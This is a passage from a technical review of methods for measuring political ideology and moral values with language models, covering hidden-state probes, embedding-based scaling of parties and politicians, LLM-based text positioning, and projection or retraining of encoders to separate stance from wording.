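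People also reveal their party when they aren't discussing politics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to guess whether Reddit users were Republicans or Democrats from comments in forums that were not about politics. Combining its most confident guesses for each user gave an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. References to Taylor Swift and Tesla, among others, increased the model's confidence. The study prompted a model rather than training a probe, but a probe trained on party labels could learn the same associations. These associations help predict someone's party but are weak evidence of what the person thinks about taxes or abortion.

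### Whether probes carry over to other texts and countries

A probe that has found ideology rather than a peculiarity of its training data should also work on other kinds of text. The direction from the tweets did not transfer cleanly. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam scored 84 prompts on topics from abortion to the best way to cook a steak, and almost all of them scored on the Republican side. Their average score was 0.169, compared with 0.080 for Republican tweets and −0.086 for Democratic ones, even though the model's answers to the prompts were balanced. The change from tweets to prompts apparently shifted the scores, much as source shifted embeddings in the earlier comparison of bills and newspapers. If the shift were the same for every prompt, their order could still be meaningful, but a single score would not show which side a text was on.

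Classifiers for news articles face a similar problem. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* that some collections label every article by its outlet's slant, so a classifier can succeed by recognizing the outlet's house style. They tested their own methods on articles that people had rated individually. Encoders fine-tuned to classify ideology, which are more flexible than probes, did not perform well on the team's documents.

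Results from other countries are mixed. Kim and colleagues applied their American probes to prompts about 411 political parties elsewhere and compared the predictions with left–right scores based on the parties' manifestos. The rank correlation was 0.53 overall, 0.92 in New Zealand and Australia, and 0.85 in the United Kingdom, but weak or negative in some other countries. Most countries have only a handful of parties, so the national figures are rough. Still, the pattern makes sense if the probes learned an American combination of social and economic positions, since the two are unrelated or combine differently in many other countries.

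Nourji's probes for the European Parliament did worse than those for Congress, even though Nourji trained them on European data. The European scores came from votes in 1999–2004, but the age of the data doesn't explain the difference, because probes for American politicians of the same period worked well. The models' training data probably contains less about most European members, and much of what exists about them is not in English. If that is the reason, probes on the members' own speeches might do better.

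The hardest test for any of these probes is to rank members of the same party. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites a 2014 study by John Aldrich, Jacob Montgomery and David Sparks, which showed that a one-dimensional model can fit votes well in a polarized legislature even if members differ on several underlying issues. A probe that predicts scores from such a model may therefore mostly detect party. Tam's labels make this even more likely, because all Democrats share one label and all Republicans share another. None of these studies reports correlations within parties, and Nourji lists controlling for party among the checks still needed.

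Another way to test a direction is to add it to a model's hidden states and see how the output changes. When Kim and colleagues did this, the strength of the change correlated with how conservative the resulting essays were (0.38 to 0.61), so the direction affects what the model writes. But the effect may not come from ideology alone, because the direction seems to combine positions on a policy with the names of organizations that each side cites. Tam pushed Llama left and right as it completed a sentence about raising the minimum wage to $15. When pushed left, it cited an Economic Policy Institute study that found benefits for workers, and when pushed right, it cited a Cato Institute study that put the cost at $1,200 per family.

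### Separating several political dimensions

Someone can be on the left economically and on the right socially, which a single left-right direction can't represent. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, therefore trained separate probes for four dimensions: equality against markets, internationalism against nationalism, liberty against authority, and progress against tradition. They had GPT-4o write left-leaning and right-leaning statements about each of 970 news headlines. Because both kinds of statement cover the same headlines, a probe can't tell them apart by topic alone.

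Across eight open models, the probes classified new statements with average accuracies of 92% to 96%. These figures are slightly inflated because they use the best-performing layer for each dimension. GPT-4o wrote all the statements from definitions built around words like "equality" and "market", so a probe could have learned how GPT-4o expresses each side.

Hu and colleagues partly addressed this concern by testing the probes on statements from an online political quiz and a website about media bias. A probe trained on left and right in general had done well on the GPT-4o statements but was less accurate on these. The four separate probes remained accurate.

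Hu and colleagues also compared directions from a different method, which finds the main axis of difference between paired statements. In an early layer of Llama 3 8B, the directions for economic equality and for authority had a cosine of 0.85, even though the researchers count the first as left-wing and the second as right-wing. By layer 28 the cosine was −0.17. Two political dimensions can therefore look very similar or almost unrelated, depending on the layer.

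This shows that the models can distinguish economic from social positions in text. Hu and colleagues chose the four dimensions in advance and used no data on anyone's opinions, so the result doesn't show that people vary along them.

### Moral foundations and basic values

Probes for moral values start from psychological theories such as Moral Foundations Theory, which lists six concerns that people draw on in moral judgment: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The first three protect individuals and the other three hold groups together. Surveys have found that the weight people give each set helps predict their political orientation, so a model that reproduced this division would capture an important way in which people differ.

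Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a probe for each of six moral concerns on three open language models. Each probe learned to distinguish sentences involving its concern from neutral sentences with a similar topic, length and structure. The six probe directions had an average cosine of about 0.26 with one another, compared with 0.013 for a similar set of non-moral concepts. The models therefore represent the concerns as distinct but related. Part of what the directions share may be emotional intensity, which Reblitz-Richardson did not rule out.

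The predicted division into two sets did not appear. The most consistent pair was care and sanctity, which were predicted to be in different sets. This is weak evidence against the division, because there are only ten ways to split six concerns into two groups of three, so even if the predicted split had fitted best, the p-value would have been 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The data are also limited, with only 64 training sentences for each probe's 2,049 parameters and 16 test sentences for each concern.

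Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, ran a more demanding test on 14 models. To build directions for five of the concerns, they averaged the hidden states for short invented scenarios about each concern and subtracted the average for other scenarios. Some of the other scenarios described breaches of social convention, so that a direction for care, for example, would not simply detect bad behavior. They then used the directions to score Reddit posts that human readers had labeled by moral concern, and the scores distinguished the posts in ways that matched the labels. This is good evidence that the directions carry over from invented scenarios to ordinary writing, which has not yet been shown for many political probes.

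*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* used principal component analysis to map directions for Schwartz's ten values inside a chat model. Two dimensions accounted for 72.5% of the variance among the directions. When the map was rotated and scaled to fit Schwartz's circle, the positions of the four broad groups of values matched with an $R^2$ of about 0.6 to 0.7. Four points are fairly easy to match this way, but all ten values also matched better than random arrangements did, which is more informative.

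These probes detect which values a text involves, but people mostly differ in how they rank values that conflict. Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on moral dilemmas, including one in which a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would prolong the patient's agony. The probes distinguished dilemmas from neutral sentences with 94.2% accuracy. Someone who puts care first will probably approve of what the nurse did, and someone who puts authority first may not. Either of them could have written the same sentence about the nurse, so even a probe that detects the conflict perfectly can't identify which of them did.

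## How well embeddings place parties and politicians

A single sentence may reveal little about its author's position, but parties and politicians produce thousands of sentences, and researchers can average over them. Averaging cancels out some, but not all, of the errors in reading individual sentences.

### Why averages can be right when single sentences are wrong

Suppose a method estimates a party's position $x$ from each of its $n$ sentences, and the estimate from sentence $i$ is $x+b+e_i$. The error $e_i$ is specific to the sentence, such as a sarcastic remark that the method takes literally. The error $b$ is the same in all of the party's sentences. If the sentence errors are independent, the average estimate has an error variance of

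$$\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the shared errors across parties and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the sentence errors. More text shrinks the sentence errors and has no effect on the shared ones.

The table gives the correlation between estimated and true positions when the true positions have a standard deviation of 1 and the sentence errors have a standard deviation of 5. In the last column, each party also has a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.5.

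| Sentences per party | Independent errors only | With shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

A method that is nearly useless on any one sentence can place parties almost perfectly if its errors are independent, but with the shared errors, the correlation stays below 0.9 no matter how much the parties write.

Shared errors arise when something other than politics, such as style, dialect or being in government, affects all of a party's texts. They leave the ranking of parties unchanged only if they affect all parties in the same way. For example, a method that halves every party's distance from the center still ranks the parties correctly.

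### Distances between parties

Nanni and colleagues tested the SemScale method on the European Parliament, and the scale it produced matched the parties' known positions only weakly. Each party's text from 1999–2004 contained 157,000 words on average, so chance variation between sentences should matter little. The cosine between the averaged texts mostly reflected something other than the parties' positions, so averaging over more text would not have helped.

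SemScale also has a problem with how it fills in the middle of the scale. With the two least similar texts fixed at −1 and 1, every other text gets the average position of all the rest, weighted by cosine similarity:

$$x_i=\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}w_{ij}x_j}{\sum_{j\neq i}w_{ij}}$$

If a third text has a cosine of 0.90 with the text at 1 and 0.80 with the text at −1, its position is 0.10/1.70, or about 0.06. Long texts in the same language tend to have similar averages, so this rule pushes most parties toward the center, and the gaps between them mean little.

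In 2020, Ludovic Rheault and Christopher Cochrane instead trained a model to predict each word in a parliamentary speech from the surrounding words and a label for the speaker's party, as *L(u)PIN* (2024) explains. Training gives each label its own list of numbers, called a party embedding, which captures how the party's word choice differs from that of others in the same context. They used principal component analysis to reduce these embeddings to two dimensions, and the resulting maps arranged British, Canadian and American parties from left to right. But *Semantic Scaling* (Burnham 2023) notes that the method is limited to legislators and separates the parties less clearly than DW-NOMINATE. The embeddings also reflect anything else that helps predict a party's words, such as the regions it represents.

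More recent work compares whole sentences. Ceron, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Additive manifesto decomposition*, measured the distance between two parties by comparing every sentence in one manifesto with every sentence in the other on the same policy domain, such as the economy, and averaging the results. If each sentence embedding has length 1, this is

$$\text{dist}(p,q)=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in p,\,j\in q}s_i\cdot s_j=1-m_p\cdot m_q$$

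where $N$ is the number of pairs, and $m_p$ and $m_q$ are the average embeddings of the two parties' sentences. Comparing all the pairs is therefore the same as averaging first and comparing once, so independent quirks of wording cancel out here too. The formula has an odd consequence, which is that a manifesto has a distance above zero from itself unless all its sentences have the same embedding.

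Ceron and colleagues then averaged the distances over 13 policy domains, weighting each equally. Without equal weights, a party that writes mostly about the climate would look far from one that writes mostly about taxes, even if they agreed on both. They report a high correlation between these averages and reference measures of how similar Germany's parties were in 2021. This evidence is limited because six parties form only 15 pairs.

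Ceron and colleagues built the policy domains from categories that human coders had assigned to the sentences. Some of these categories come in opposing versions, such as "Military: Positive" and "Military: Negative". When they grouped the categories by average embedding distance, the opposing versions always ended up in the same group. The researchers wanted this result, because a policy domain should include both sides, but it means that topic affected the distance much more than stance did. The method can detect disagreement only because it then holds the topic roughly constant and averages over many sentences.

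Before measuring distances, they also whitened the embeddings, which means subtracting the average embedding and rescaling the space so that the embeddings vary equally in every direction, much like the rescaling step in LEACE. Suppose one coordinate records topic as 4 or −4, and another records stance as 1 or −1. Two sentences on the same topic with opposite stances, (4, 1) and (4, −1), have a cosine of 0.88. After whitening they become (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0, so stance counts as much as topic. Whitening improved the results for all four encoders in preliminary tests. However, it uses no information about politics, so it magnifies every direction in which the embeddings vary little, including those that contain only noise.

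### Training on hand-coded manifestos

An alternative is to train an encoder on the positions themselves, as Golub and Padó did in *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling* (2026). They used data from the Manifesto Project, whose coders have assigned the sentences of more than 3,200 party manifestos to detailed policy categories. The training set contained 1,005 manifestos from 2000–2018, with over a million sentences, and the test set contained 147 from 2019–2023, with 163,000 sentences. All the texts were machine translations into English.

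They estimated two scales. RILE runs from left to right and mainly reflects economic policy. GAL-TAN covers social and cultural issues, and runs from green, alternative and liberal to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. The scores are

$$\text{RILE}=\frac{R-L}{R+L+O},\qquad \text{GAL-TAN}=\frac{G-T}{G+T+O}$$

where $R$, $L$, $G$ and $T$ are the numbers of right, left, GAL and TAN sentences, and $O$ is the number of other sentences. Golub and Padó fine-tuned encoders to label each sentence, then put the counts into the formulas. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the resulting scores had rank correlations with the hand-coded ones of 0.88 for RILE and 0.83 for GAL-TAN.

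The labels for individual sentences were much less accurate. The encoder misclassified more than 30% of the sentences that coders had marked as right, left, GAL or TAN. For RILE, it labeled 75% of all sentences correctly, but a program that always answered "other" would have scored 63%.

The training data contain far more "other" sentences than political ones, so the encoder tends to mislabel political sentences as "other". A manifesto with 30% right-wing and 10% left-wing sentences has a RILE score of 0.20. If the encoder labels 30% of each as "other", the shares fall to 21% and 7%, and the score falls to 0.14. When all parties lose about the same fraction, their order doesn't change, which is why the rank correlations can be so high. But the parties look closer together than they are, so measuring polarization with these scores would underestimate it.

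Golub and Padó also trained encoders to predict a score directly from a stretch of text, and their results suggest that sentences in the same manifesto share many errors. The mean squared error for RILE was 0.23 on single sentences. The test manifestos averaged about 1,100 sentences, so if the errors were independent, averaging would have reduced this to roughly 0.0002. The actual error was 0.009, more than 40 times as large. Part of the difference comes from short manifestos, where fewer errors cancel out, and part from the pull toward the center. Using stretches of about 100 sentences reduced the error to 0.006 and brought the spread of the scores closer to the correct one. The length of the stretches made little difference to the ranking.

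Better labels may be hard to get, because human coders also disagree. In an earlier study, coders sorted about 1,700 English sentences into right, left and other. Their agreement corresponded to an F1 score of 0.66, the same as the encoder's agreement with the coders in the new data. So some of the encoder's apparent mistakes are probably the coders'.

These results depend heavily on retraining the encoder. When Golub and Padó left all-mpnet-base-v2 unchanged and trained only a small classifier on its embeddings, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.68. For the encoder ModernBERT, they rose from 0.36 and 0.57 to 0.87 and 0.83 with retraining. Without retraining, embeddings can therefore contain much information about party positions, but the amount varies widely between encoders.

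The training labels also matter. Golub and Padó trained all-mpnet-base-v2 to place sentences from the same party close together, then trained a classifier on the new embeddings. The correlations were 0.36 and 0.44, well below those for the unchanged encoder. Whitening raised them to 0.51 and 0.55. An encoder can apparently learn to tell parties apart by features that have little to do with left and right. Grouping sentences by their political labels instead gave 0.81 and 0.74. Whitening raised these slightly, to 0.83 and 0.77, but for ModernBERT it reduced the RILE correlation from 0.80 to 0.17, so it doesn't reliably help.

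### Testing a second dimension

The GAL-TAN result is valuable because most text scaling estimates only left and right. But in the training data, parties on the economic right tend to be socially traditional, and the two scales have a correlation of 0.48 in strength (its sign should be negative, since the formula makes the GAL end positive). Predicting GAL-TAN from RILE scores alone would therefore give a correlation of about 0.48. The encoder reaches 0.83, which is far higher, so its embeddings must capture something beyond left and right.

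Learning both scales at once did not help, though Golub and Padó had expected it to because the scales are linked. Joint training gave correlations of 0.87 and 0.84, which are statistically indistinguishable from the results of training on each scale separately. The encoder seemed to learn the two tasks independently.

The hardest parties to place are those that combine economic and social positions in unusual ways, such as economically left parties with traditional social views. The training data contain no sentences labeled both left and TAN. An average over all 147 manifestos could look good even if the encoder misplaced these parties, so it would help to know their errors separately.

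The test is also lenient because the new manifestos come from countries in the training data, and many parties probably appear in both sets. Parties rarely change position completely between elections, so each party's previous score might predict its new one quite well. Comparing that prediction with the encoder's would show how much the encoder learned from the new text.

### Asking a language model for positions

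Researchers can also skip embeddings and prompt a language model. *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging* (Le Mens and Gallego, 2023) uses the simplest version, in which a model scores each tweet or sentence on a scale from 0 to 100 and the average score is the position of the politician or party. The model can answer "NA" if the text isn't political.

Burnham's method, Semantic Scaling, measures stances instead. A fairly small model, trained to recognize when one text implies another, checks whether each text supports statements such as "The author of this text supports Republicans." The resulting counts then go into a version of the voting model that uses stances in place of votes. This lets the researcher choose which issues define the scale.

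In *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) had a model summarize in 300 to 400 words what a manifesto says about an issue, then had models score the summary from 1 to 7. They used three models for both steps and averaged up to 18 scores for each party and issue. Scoring whole manifestos without summarizing them first gave much worse results.

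Engström, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Speech-Based Measurement of Polarization Using Text-as-Data*, use embeddings to find the topic, which embeddings do best, and a language model to judge the stance. For each member of the Swedish parliament, they use sentence embeddings to find the three passages from the member's speeches in the previous year that are closest to a policy proposal. Based on those passages, a language model then answers a survey question about the proposal as the member would. The members themselves had answered the same questions in surveys between 1998 and 2022.

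| Method | Texts | Reference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Mens and Gallego, best models | Tweets, manifestos, speeches | Votes and human ratings | Above 0.90 |
| Burnham | Tweets and newsletters, US Congress | DW-NOMINATE | 0.95 |
| Benoit and colleagues | 235 manifestos in 21 languages | Expert surveys | 0.87–0.92 on most issues |
| Engström and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Swedish speeches | Surveys of members | 0.89 |
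| Engström and colleagues, Mistral Small | Swedish speeches | Surveys of members | 0.44 |
| Golub and Padó, Olmo 3 | 147 manifestos | Hand-coded RILE | 0.67 |

The best of these results match the reference scores about as closely as the reliability of those scores allows. When Benoit and colleagues randomly split a panel of experts in two, the two halves' ratings correlated at about 0.90 on most issues. Le Mens and Gallego's method also outperformed classifiers trained on about a million congressional tweets, particularly at telling members of the same party apart.

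Some models clearly failed. Olmo 3, a small open model, did worse than a classifier trained on unchanged all-mpnet-base-v2 embeddings. Mistral Small almost completely failed to order Sweden's parties on NATO membership, while GPT-4.1 ordered them perfectly. The weak models are small, so their results don't show what the best current models can do, but researchers can't assume that a method that worked with one model will work with another.

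A text measure can also correlate highly with its reference partly because both contain the same error. Burnham's scale places the progressive Democrats of the Squad nearer the center than most people would expect, because they criticize Democratic leaders more often than their colleagues do. DW-NOMINATE also places them nearer the center, because of their protest votes. Dissent from the party therefore counts as moderation in both measures, which raises the correlation between them.

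In Sweden, GPT-4.1 scored every party 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than the survey did on a five-point scale. Engström and colleagues conclude that members sound more extreme in speeches than in surveys. But the top of the scale means "very bad proposal", so higher scores for every party indicate more opposition to the proposals, not more extreme views on both sides. The parties were also slightly less spread out in the speech scores (standard deviation 0.98) than in the survey (1.10).

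### Whether the model uses the text or recognizes the speaker

The ChatGPT scale of US senators used only their names, parties and states, but came very close to NOMINATE. So a model that can infer who wrote a text might place the author well without using the text's argument. This matters most for people the model has no information about, such as participants in a local consultation, because it can't place them by identifying them.

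Le Mens and Gallego don't tell the model who wrote a tweet, although the tweet may reveal it. Their best evidence is a test on 899 individual tweets, all written after GPT-4's training data ended. They compared the models' scores with the average ratings of people who read the tweets, and the best models also matched those ratings among tweets from the same party. A politician's reputation can't explain why two tweets by that politician get different scores.

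Benoit and colleagues checked whether recognizing a party affected its scores by deleting party names from their summaries and scoring them again. The new scores correlated with the old at 0.99, so names had little effect on the scoring step. But the models that wrote the summaries were given the full manifestos, names included, so a summary could already reflect a party's reputation. When a manifesto didn't mention an issue, GPT-4o tended to infer a position from the manifesto's overall ideology, and such guesses may be influenced more by what the model learned about the party in training.

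Their results on decentralization are better evidence that the models used the text. Experts thought the parties differed widely on whether to move power to regions and towns, but nearly all the manifestos favored it. The models' scores followed the manifestos and agreed less well with the experts. If the scores had only reflected the parties' reputations, they should have matched the experts here too.

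This is hard to settle for other issues because the result depends on which reference the scores are compared with. Golub and Padó report that Benoit and colleagues' scores correlated with the Manifesto Project's hand-coded positions at only 0.57 on taxes and spending and 0.68 on social policy. One explanation is that the models, like the experts, draw on what they know about the parties. Another is that the hand-coded positions come from counting sentences, which is a poor way to measure a position because a mild sentence counts as much as a radical one. A test on 23 coalition agreements supports the second explanation. A coalition's agreed policy should lie between its members' positions, and it did so more often with the models' scores than with the hand-coded ones on every issue except decentralization.

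Changes over time offer another way to check whether the model relies on parties' reputations, which change slowly. In Sweden, GPT-4.1's estimates of how polarized the parties were on refugee policy rose and fell with the survey's, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The correlation was 0.21 for NATO and −0.04 for nuclear power, even though the model ordered the parties well on both issues. These figures are rough because there were only seven surveys. The pattern would fit a model that relied partly on long-standing reputations, but it could also arise if speeches and private opinions change at different times.

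Language models can place less familiar parties quite differently when they read documents than when they rely on recall. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, had nine language models place parties in the Middle East and North Africa. The models agreed closely with one another, which could mean that they were right or that they had learned the same mistakes from similar training data. In an early test, having one model score the same positions again from cited documents changed the placements more than switching to a different model did.

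A more direct test would be to attach the wrong party's name to a manifesto and measure how far the manifesto's score moves. Researchers could also remove names, places and slogans before giving the text to the model.

Most of this evidence concerns whole parties, which are easier to place than individuals. Le Mens and Gallego provide some of the best evidence about individuals. They averaged the scores of 100 tweets from each of 98 senators, and the best models' scores correlated strongly with the senators' votes, both overall and within each party. But few people outside politics write that much about it. Someone who posts three comments in an online consultation provides very little text to average. If errors are independent, as in the earlier example, averaging three sentences would produce a correlation of only 0.33 with the person's true position.

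## How projection and retraining change what distance means

Averaging helps little when people write only a few comments, so researchers have also tried to change the distance itself. One approach keeps the encoder fixed and uses votes to learn which directions in the embedding matter. Two others retrain the encoder, the first on opinions rewritten so that wording and stance conflict, and the second on records of who votes with whom. The approaches use different labels, which largely determine what the new distance measures.

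### Learning a projection from votes

Blair and colleagues took the embeddings that Sentence-T5-XL gives to participants' own texts and to the statements they voted on. From the votes, they learned a matrix $L$ that turns each embedding into a list of only 20 numbers. If $a$ is the embedding of a participant's text and $x$ that of a statement, the predicted utility of the statement is

$$U(a,x)=-\|L^\top a-L^\top x\|^2$$

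This is the spatial model of voting again, with $L^\top a$ as the participant's ideal point. The probability that the participant prefers statement $p$ to statement $n$ is

$$P(p\text{ over }n)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(a,p)-U(a,n))}}$$

and training looks for the $L$ that makes the participants' actual preferences most probable. LEACE uses labels to find directions to remove, whereas this method uses votes to find directions to keep.

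In a simplified embedding with two coordinates, the first represents wording and the second represents stance. A participant's text is at (3, 1), a near-copy with the opposite stance is at (3, −1), and a differently worded statement with the same stance is at (0, 1). The near-copy is closer to the participant's text, at a distance of 2 compared with 3. If $L$ keeps only the second coordinate, the distances become 2 and 0, and the predicted probability that the participant prefers the same-stance statement to the near-copy is $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 0.98. Projection had a similar effect in the earlier legal/illegal example, where the near-copy's cosine similarity to the original fell from 0.87 to −0.74 and the paraphrase's rose from 0.82 to 0.99.

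Blair and colleagues fitted a separate projection for each of their 11 datasets and tested each one on participants left out of training. On average, the projections got 77.6% of natural triplets right, compared with 65.2% for plain cosine similarity. They also got 81.1% of hard triplets right, up from 48.3%, although they weren't trained on any rewritten opinions.

Some of the gain on natural data may come from learning which statements are popular. The test participants voted on many of the same statements as the training participants, and each survey had only five to ten. If 80% of people prefer one statement to another, a method that always predicts the popular one is right 80% of the time without using anyone's text. The hard triplets contain new statements, so popularity matters less there, but a projection that favored the majority's side would still be right about everyone in the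 majority. Comparing the projection with a popularity ranking would show how much it learns about individuals.

### What the projection depends on

To find out which parts of the formula matter, Blair and colleagues changed one part at a time:

| Version | Natural triplets (%) | Hard triplets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance after a linear map | 77.6 | 81.1 |
| Neural network in place of the linear map | 73.5 | 66.5 |
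| Separate maps for participants and statements | 77.0 | 73.7 |
| Dot product in place of distance | 77.9 | 73.3 |

The neural network can bend the space as well as stretch and rotate it, but it did worse than the linear map, probably because it overfitted the training votes. A linear map is therefore enough to find the information, as it was in the probes of politicians' ideology.

The evidence for using distance is weaker. Distance and a dot product give different predictions about what moderates prefer, as in the earlier example. If the spatial model is right about moderates, distance should predict votes better, but the two measures did equally well on natural data. Distance did better only on the hard triplets, which nobody had voted on.

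Accuracy rose as Blair and colleagues increased the number of dimensions from 1 to 20, then leveled off. The projection keeps any direction that helps predict votes, which could include how well written a statement is or a phrase that happens to be common on one side, so this result doesn't mean that people disagree along 20 dimensions.

The method needed only about 50 labeled comparisons on a topic to beat the best general-purpose encoder in the study, and its accuracy stopped improving at about 1,000. A participant who approves of five statements and rejects ten supplies 50 comparisons, although 50 comparisons from several people would be more informative.

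The projected distances also track strength of agreement more closely. For the two abortion surveys, the rank correlation between similarity and participants' ratings rose from 0.44 to 0.63 in one and from 0.42 to 0.72 in the other. The correlations after projection are probably too high, because they include participants whose ratings helped train the projection. For the chatbot survey, the correlation rose only from 0.25 to 0.33.

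It is less clear that the projection helps to group people. Blair and colleagues clustered the Remesh participants and compared people's approval of comments from their own cluster with their approval of comments from other clusters. The gap averaged 6.6 percentage points with the projection and 5.6 without it, and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from −1.3 to 3.1 points. On foreign intervention, with people divided into eight clusters, the gap was 7.7 points with the original embeddings and 0.7 with the projection.

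A linear map can only use information already in the embedding. But the votes determine which directions it keeps, and a different group of voters could produce a different projection from the same embeddings. Blair and colleagues learned a separate projection for each topic and did not test one topic's projection on another, so their results don't show that a single set of directions captures disagreement in general.

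### Retraining on rewritten opinions

A new consultation has no votes to learn from. For this case, Blair and colleagues developed decorrelated preference tuning, which retrains the encoder on invented opinions. They collected 2,000 political and social issues, had Claude Sonnet 4 write five opinions on each, and had GPT-4o turn these into hard triplets. For an original $a$, a same-stance rewrite $p$ and an opposite-stance rewrite $n$, the loss is

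$$\ell=\log\left(1+e^{-(\cos(a,p)-\cos(a,n))}\right)$$

The loss falls as the original moves closer to the rewrite that shares its stance, relative to the one that shares its wording.

A theorem describes how this should affect the weight of wording. Let $\Delta_S$ be the preference part of the difference between the two cosines, as defined earlier, and $\Delta_\perp$ the rest, including wording. Let $\lambda$ be the weight on $\Delta_\perp$, which is 1 for ordinary cosine similarity. The average loss is then

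$$R(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-(\Delta_S+\lambda\Delta_\perp)}\right)\right]$$

The theorem assumes that

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_\perp\mid a_S,p_S,n_S]\le 0$$

and that this average is below zero at least some of the time. In words, among triplets with the same preference parts, wording never favors the right answer on average, and sometimes it favors the wrong one. It follows that $R(\lambda)<R(1)$ for every $\lambda$ from 0 up to but not including 1, so giving wording less weight reduces the loss.

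The proof uses the shape of $R$. Its slope at $\lambda=0$ is

$$R'(0)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\Delta_\perp}{1+e^{\Delta_S}}\right]$$

which is positive under the assumption. $R$ is also convex, meaning that its slope never decreases, so it must keep rising from 0 to 1.

By the same argument, the loss keeps falling after the weight of wording, $\lambda$, reaches zero. Suppose stance contributes 0.05 to the difference and wording contributes −0.10. With $\lambda=1$ the total is −0.05, and the encoder is wrong. With $\lambda=0$ the total is 0.05, and with $\lambda=-1$ it is 0.15, so the loss is lower still. An encoder trained for too long would therefore treat shared wording as a sign of disagreement. Blair and colleagues avoid this by stopping after 46 training steps on 750 triplets.

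The theorem also applies only to hard triplets and to a fixed embedding with an adjustable weight. Real training changes the encoder in other ways, and the theorem doesn't guarantee better predictions on natural data, where wording often points to the right answer. In practice, the gains on natural data were much smaller:

| Encoder | Natural, before (%) | Natural, after (%) | Hard, before (%) | Hard, after (%) |
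|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 68.6 | 48.3 | 80.0 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 63.0 | 26.7 | 78.7 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2 | 61.1 | 6.3 | 32.8 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 8.2 | 27.4 |

Two of the four encoders still did worse than guessing on hard triplets after retraining. With participants weighted equally, Sentence-T5-XL gained 2.0 points on natural data. Accuracy improved for 52% of participants and fell for 31%. GPT-4o attributed 61% of the remaining errors to similar wording, so retraining only partly solved the problem it was meant to fix.

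The encoder's result doesn't seem to come from learning patterns specific to GPT-4o, even though the same GPT-4o instructions produced both the training triplets and the hard test triplets. When the training triplets came from other prompts or from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the encoder scored between 79.2% and 80.6% on the same test.

Another experiment casts more doubt on what the hard triplets measure. Blair and colleagues trained Sentence-T5-XL on easy triplets, in which the same-stance statement nearly copied the original and the opposite-stance statement used different words. Wording favors the right answer in these triplets, so the theorem's assumption fails. Accuracy on hard triplets still rose from 48.3% to 71.1%, while accuracy on natural data fell from 65.2% to 64.3%. Much of the gain on hard triplets may come from showing the encoder pairs of opposing opinions, rather than from reducing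 the weight of wording. A method can also do much better on hard triplets without predicting people's votes any better.

Other tests suggest that the full method helps modestly with real opinions. Rank correlations with participants' ratings rose to 0.61 and 0.54 for the abortion surveys and 0.39 for the chatbot survey. These figures are more trustworthy than the projection's because the full method used no data from the surveys. The gap in approval between clusters rose from 5.6 to 6.7 points, a statistically significant improvement.

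Projection and retraining also work together. Learning the projection on the retrained encoder left accuracy on natural data almost unchanged, at 78.0%, but raised accuracy on hard triplets from 81.1% to 87.4%. Blair and colleagues suspect that the original projection kept some directions that reflect wording because they help predict votes in natural data, and that retraining made those directions less prominent.

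Because the retraining used only 750 examples, it probably brings out information about stance that the encoder already had. It also transfers across topics to some extent, since none of the 11 test conversations contributed to the training data. However, each triplet covers only one issue, so the method can teach an encoder that supporting and opposing a higher minimum wage are far apart, but not that supporters of a higher minimum wage tend to support access to abortion.

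### When stance crowds out topic

Retraining for stance can make an encoder worse at recognizing topic. Sparacino and colleagues retrained their three encoders to find arguments for or against a claim, treating arguments on the wrong side of the same claim as non-matches. On the 71 claims described earlier, the share of Qwen3-Embedding-8B's results from the wrong side fell from 39.7% to 2%.

On a separate set of claims, however, the share of retrieved arguments that took the requested side of a different claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and from 7.5% to 22.6% for Instructor-XL. Sparacino and colleagues call this topical collapse. When the candidates are all about the same claim, topic doesn't distinguish them, so training rewards attention to words like "supporting" and "attacking". The collapse occurred even though the loss also treated arguments about other claims in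 the same batch as non-matches.

To counter it, they used a mixture of non-matches: a third from the wrong side of the same claim, a third from the requested side of other claims, and a third that matched neither the claim nor the side. The results for Instructor-XL on 750 claims show the tradeoff:

| Non-matches used in retraining | Wrong side of the claim (%) | Requested side of a different claim (%) |
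|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 41.1 | 2.7 |
| Same claim only | 17.5 | 10.1 |
| Mixture | 31.4 | 5.1 |

The mixture recovered most of the lost topic accuracy but erased more than half of the improvement in stance. BGE-Large had a similar problem. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the most capable of the three, did better on both. When Sparacino and colleagues added synthetic arguments that reversed the stance while keeping much of the wording, the share of Qwen3's results that were about different claims fell from 11.7% to 7.8%. Qwen3 then found the right claim and the right side 84.5% of the time.

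Blair and colleagues' main training loss contains no comparisons between topics, and each of their tests stays within one conversation, so their encoder could have become somewhat worse at telling topics apart without affecting the results. This would matter little in a consultation about one policy, but it could be misleading in a collection that covers many. For example, a space organized by support and opposition could place support for a higher minimum wage near support for abortion restrictions, even if different people hold the two views.

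### Labels for stance and political slant

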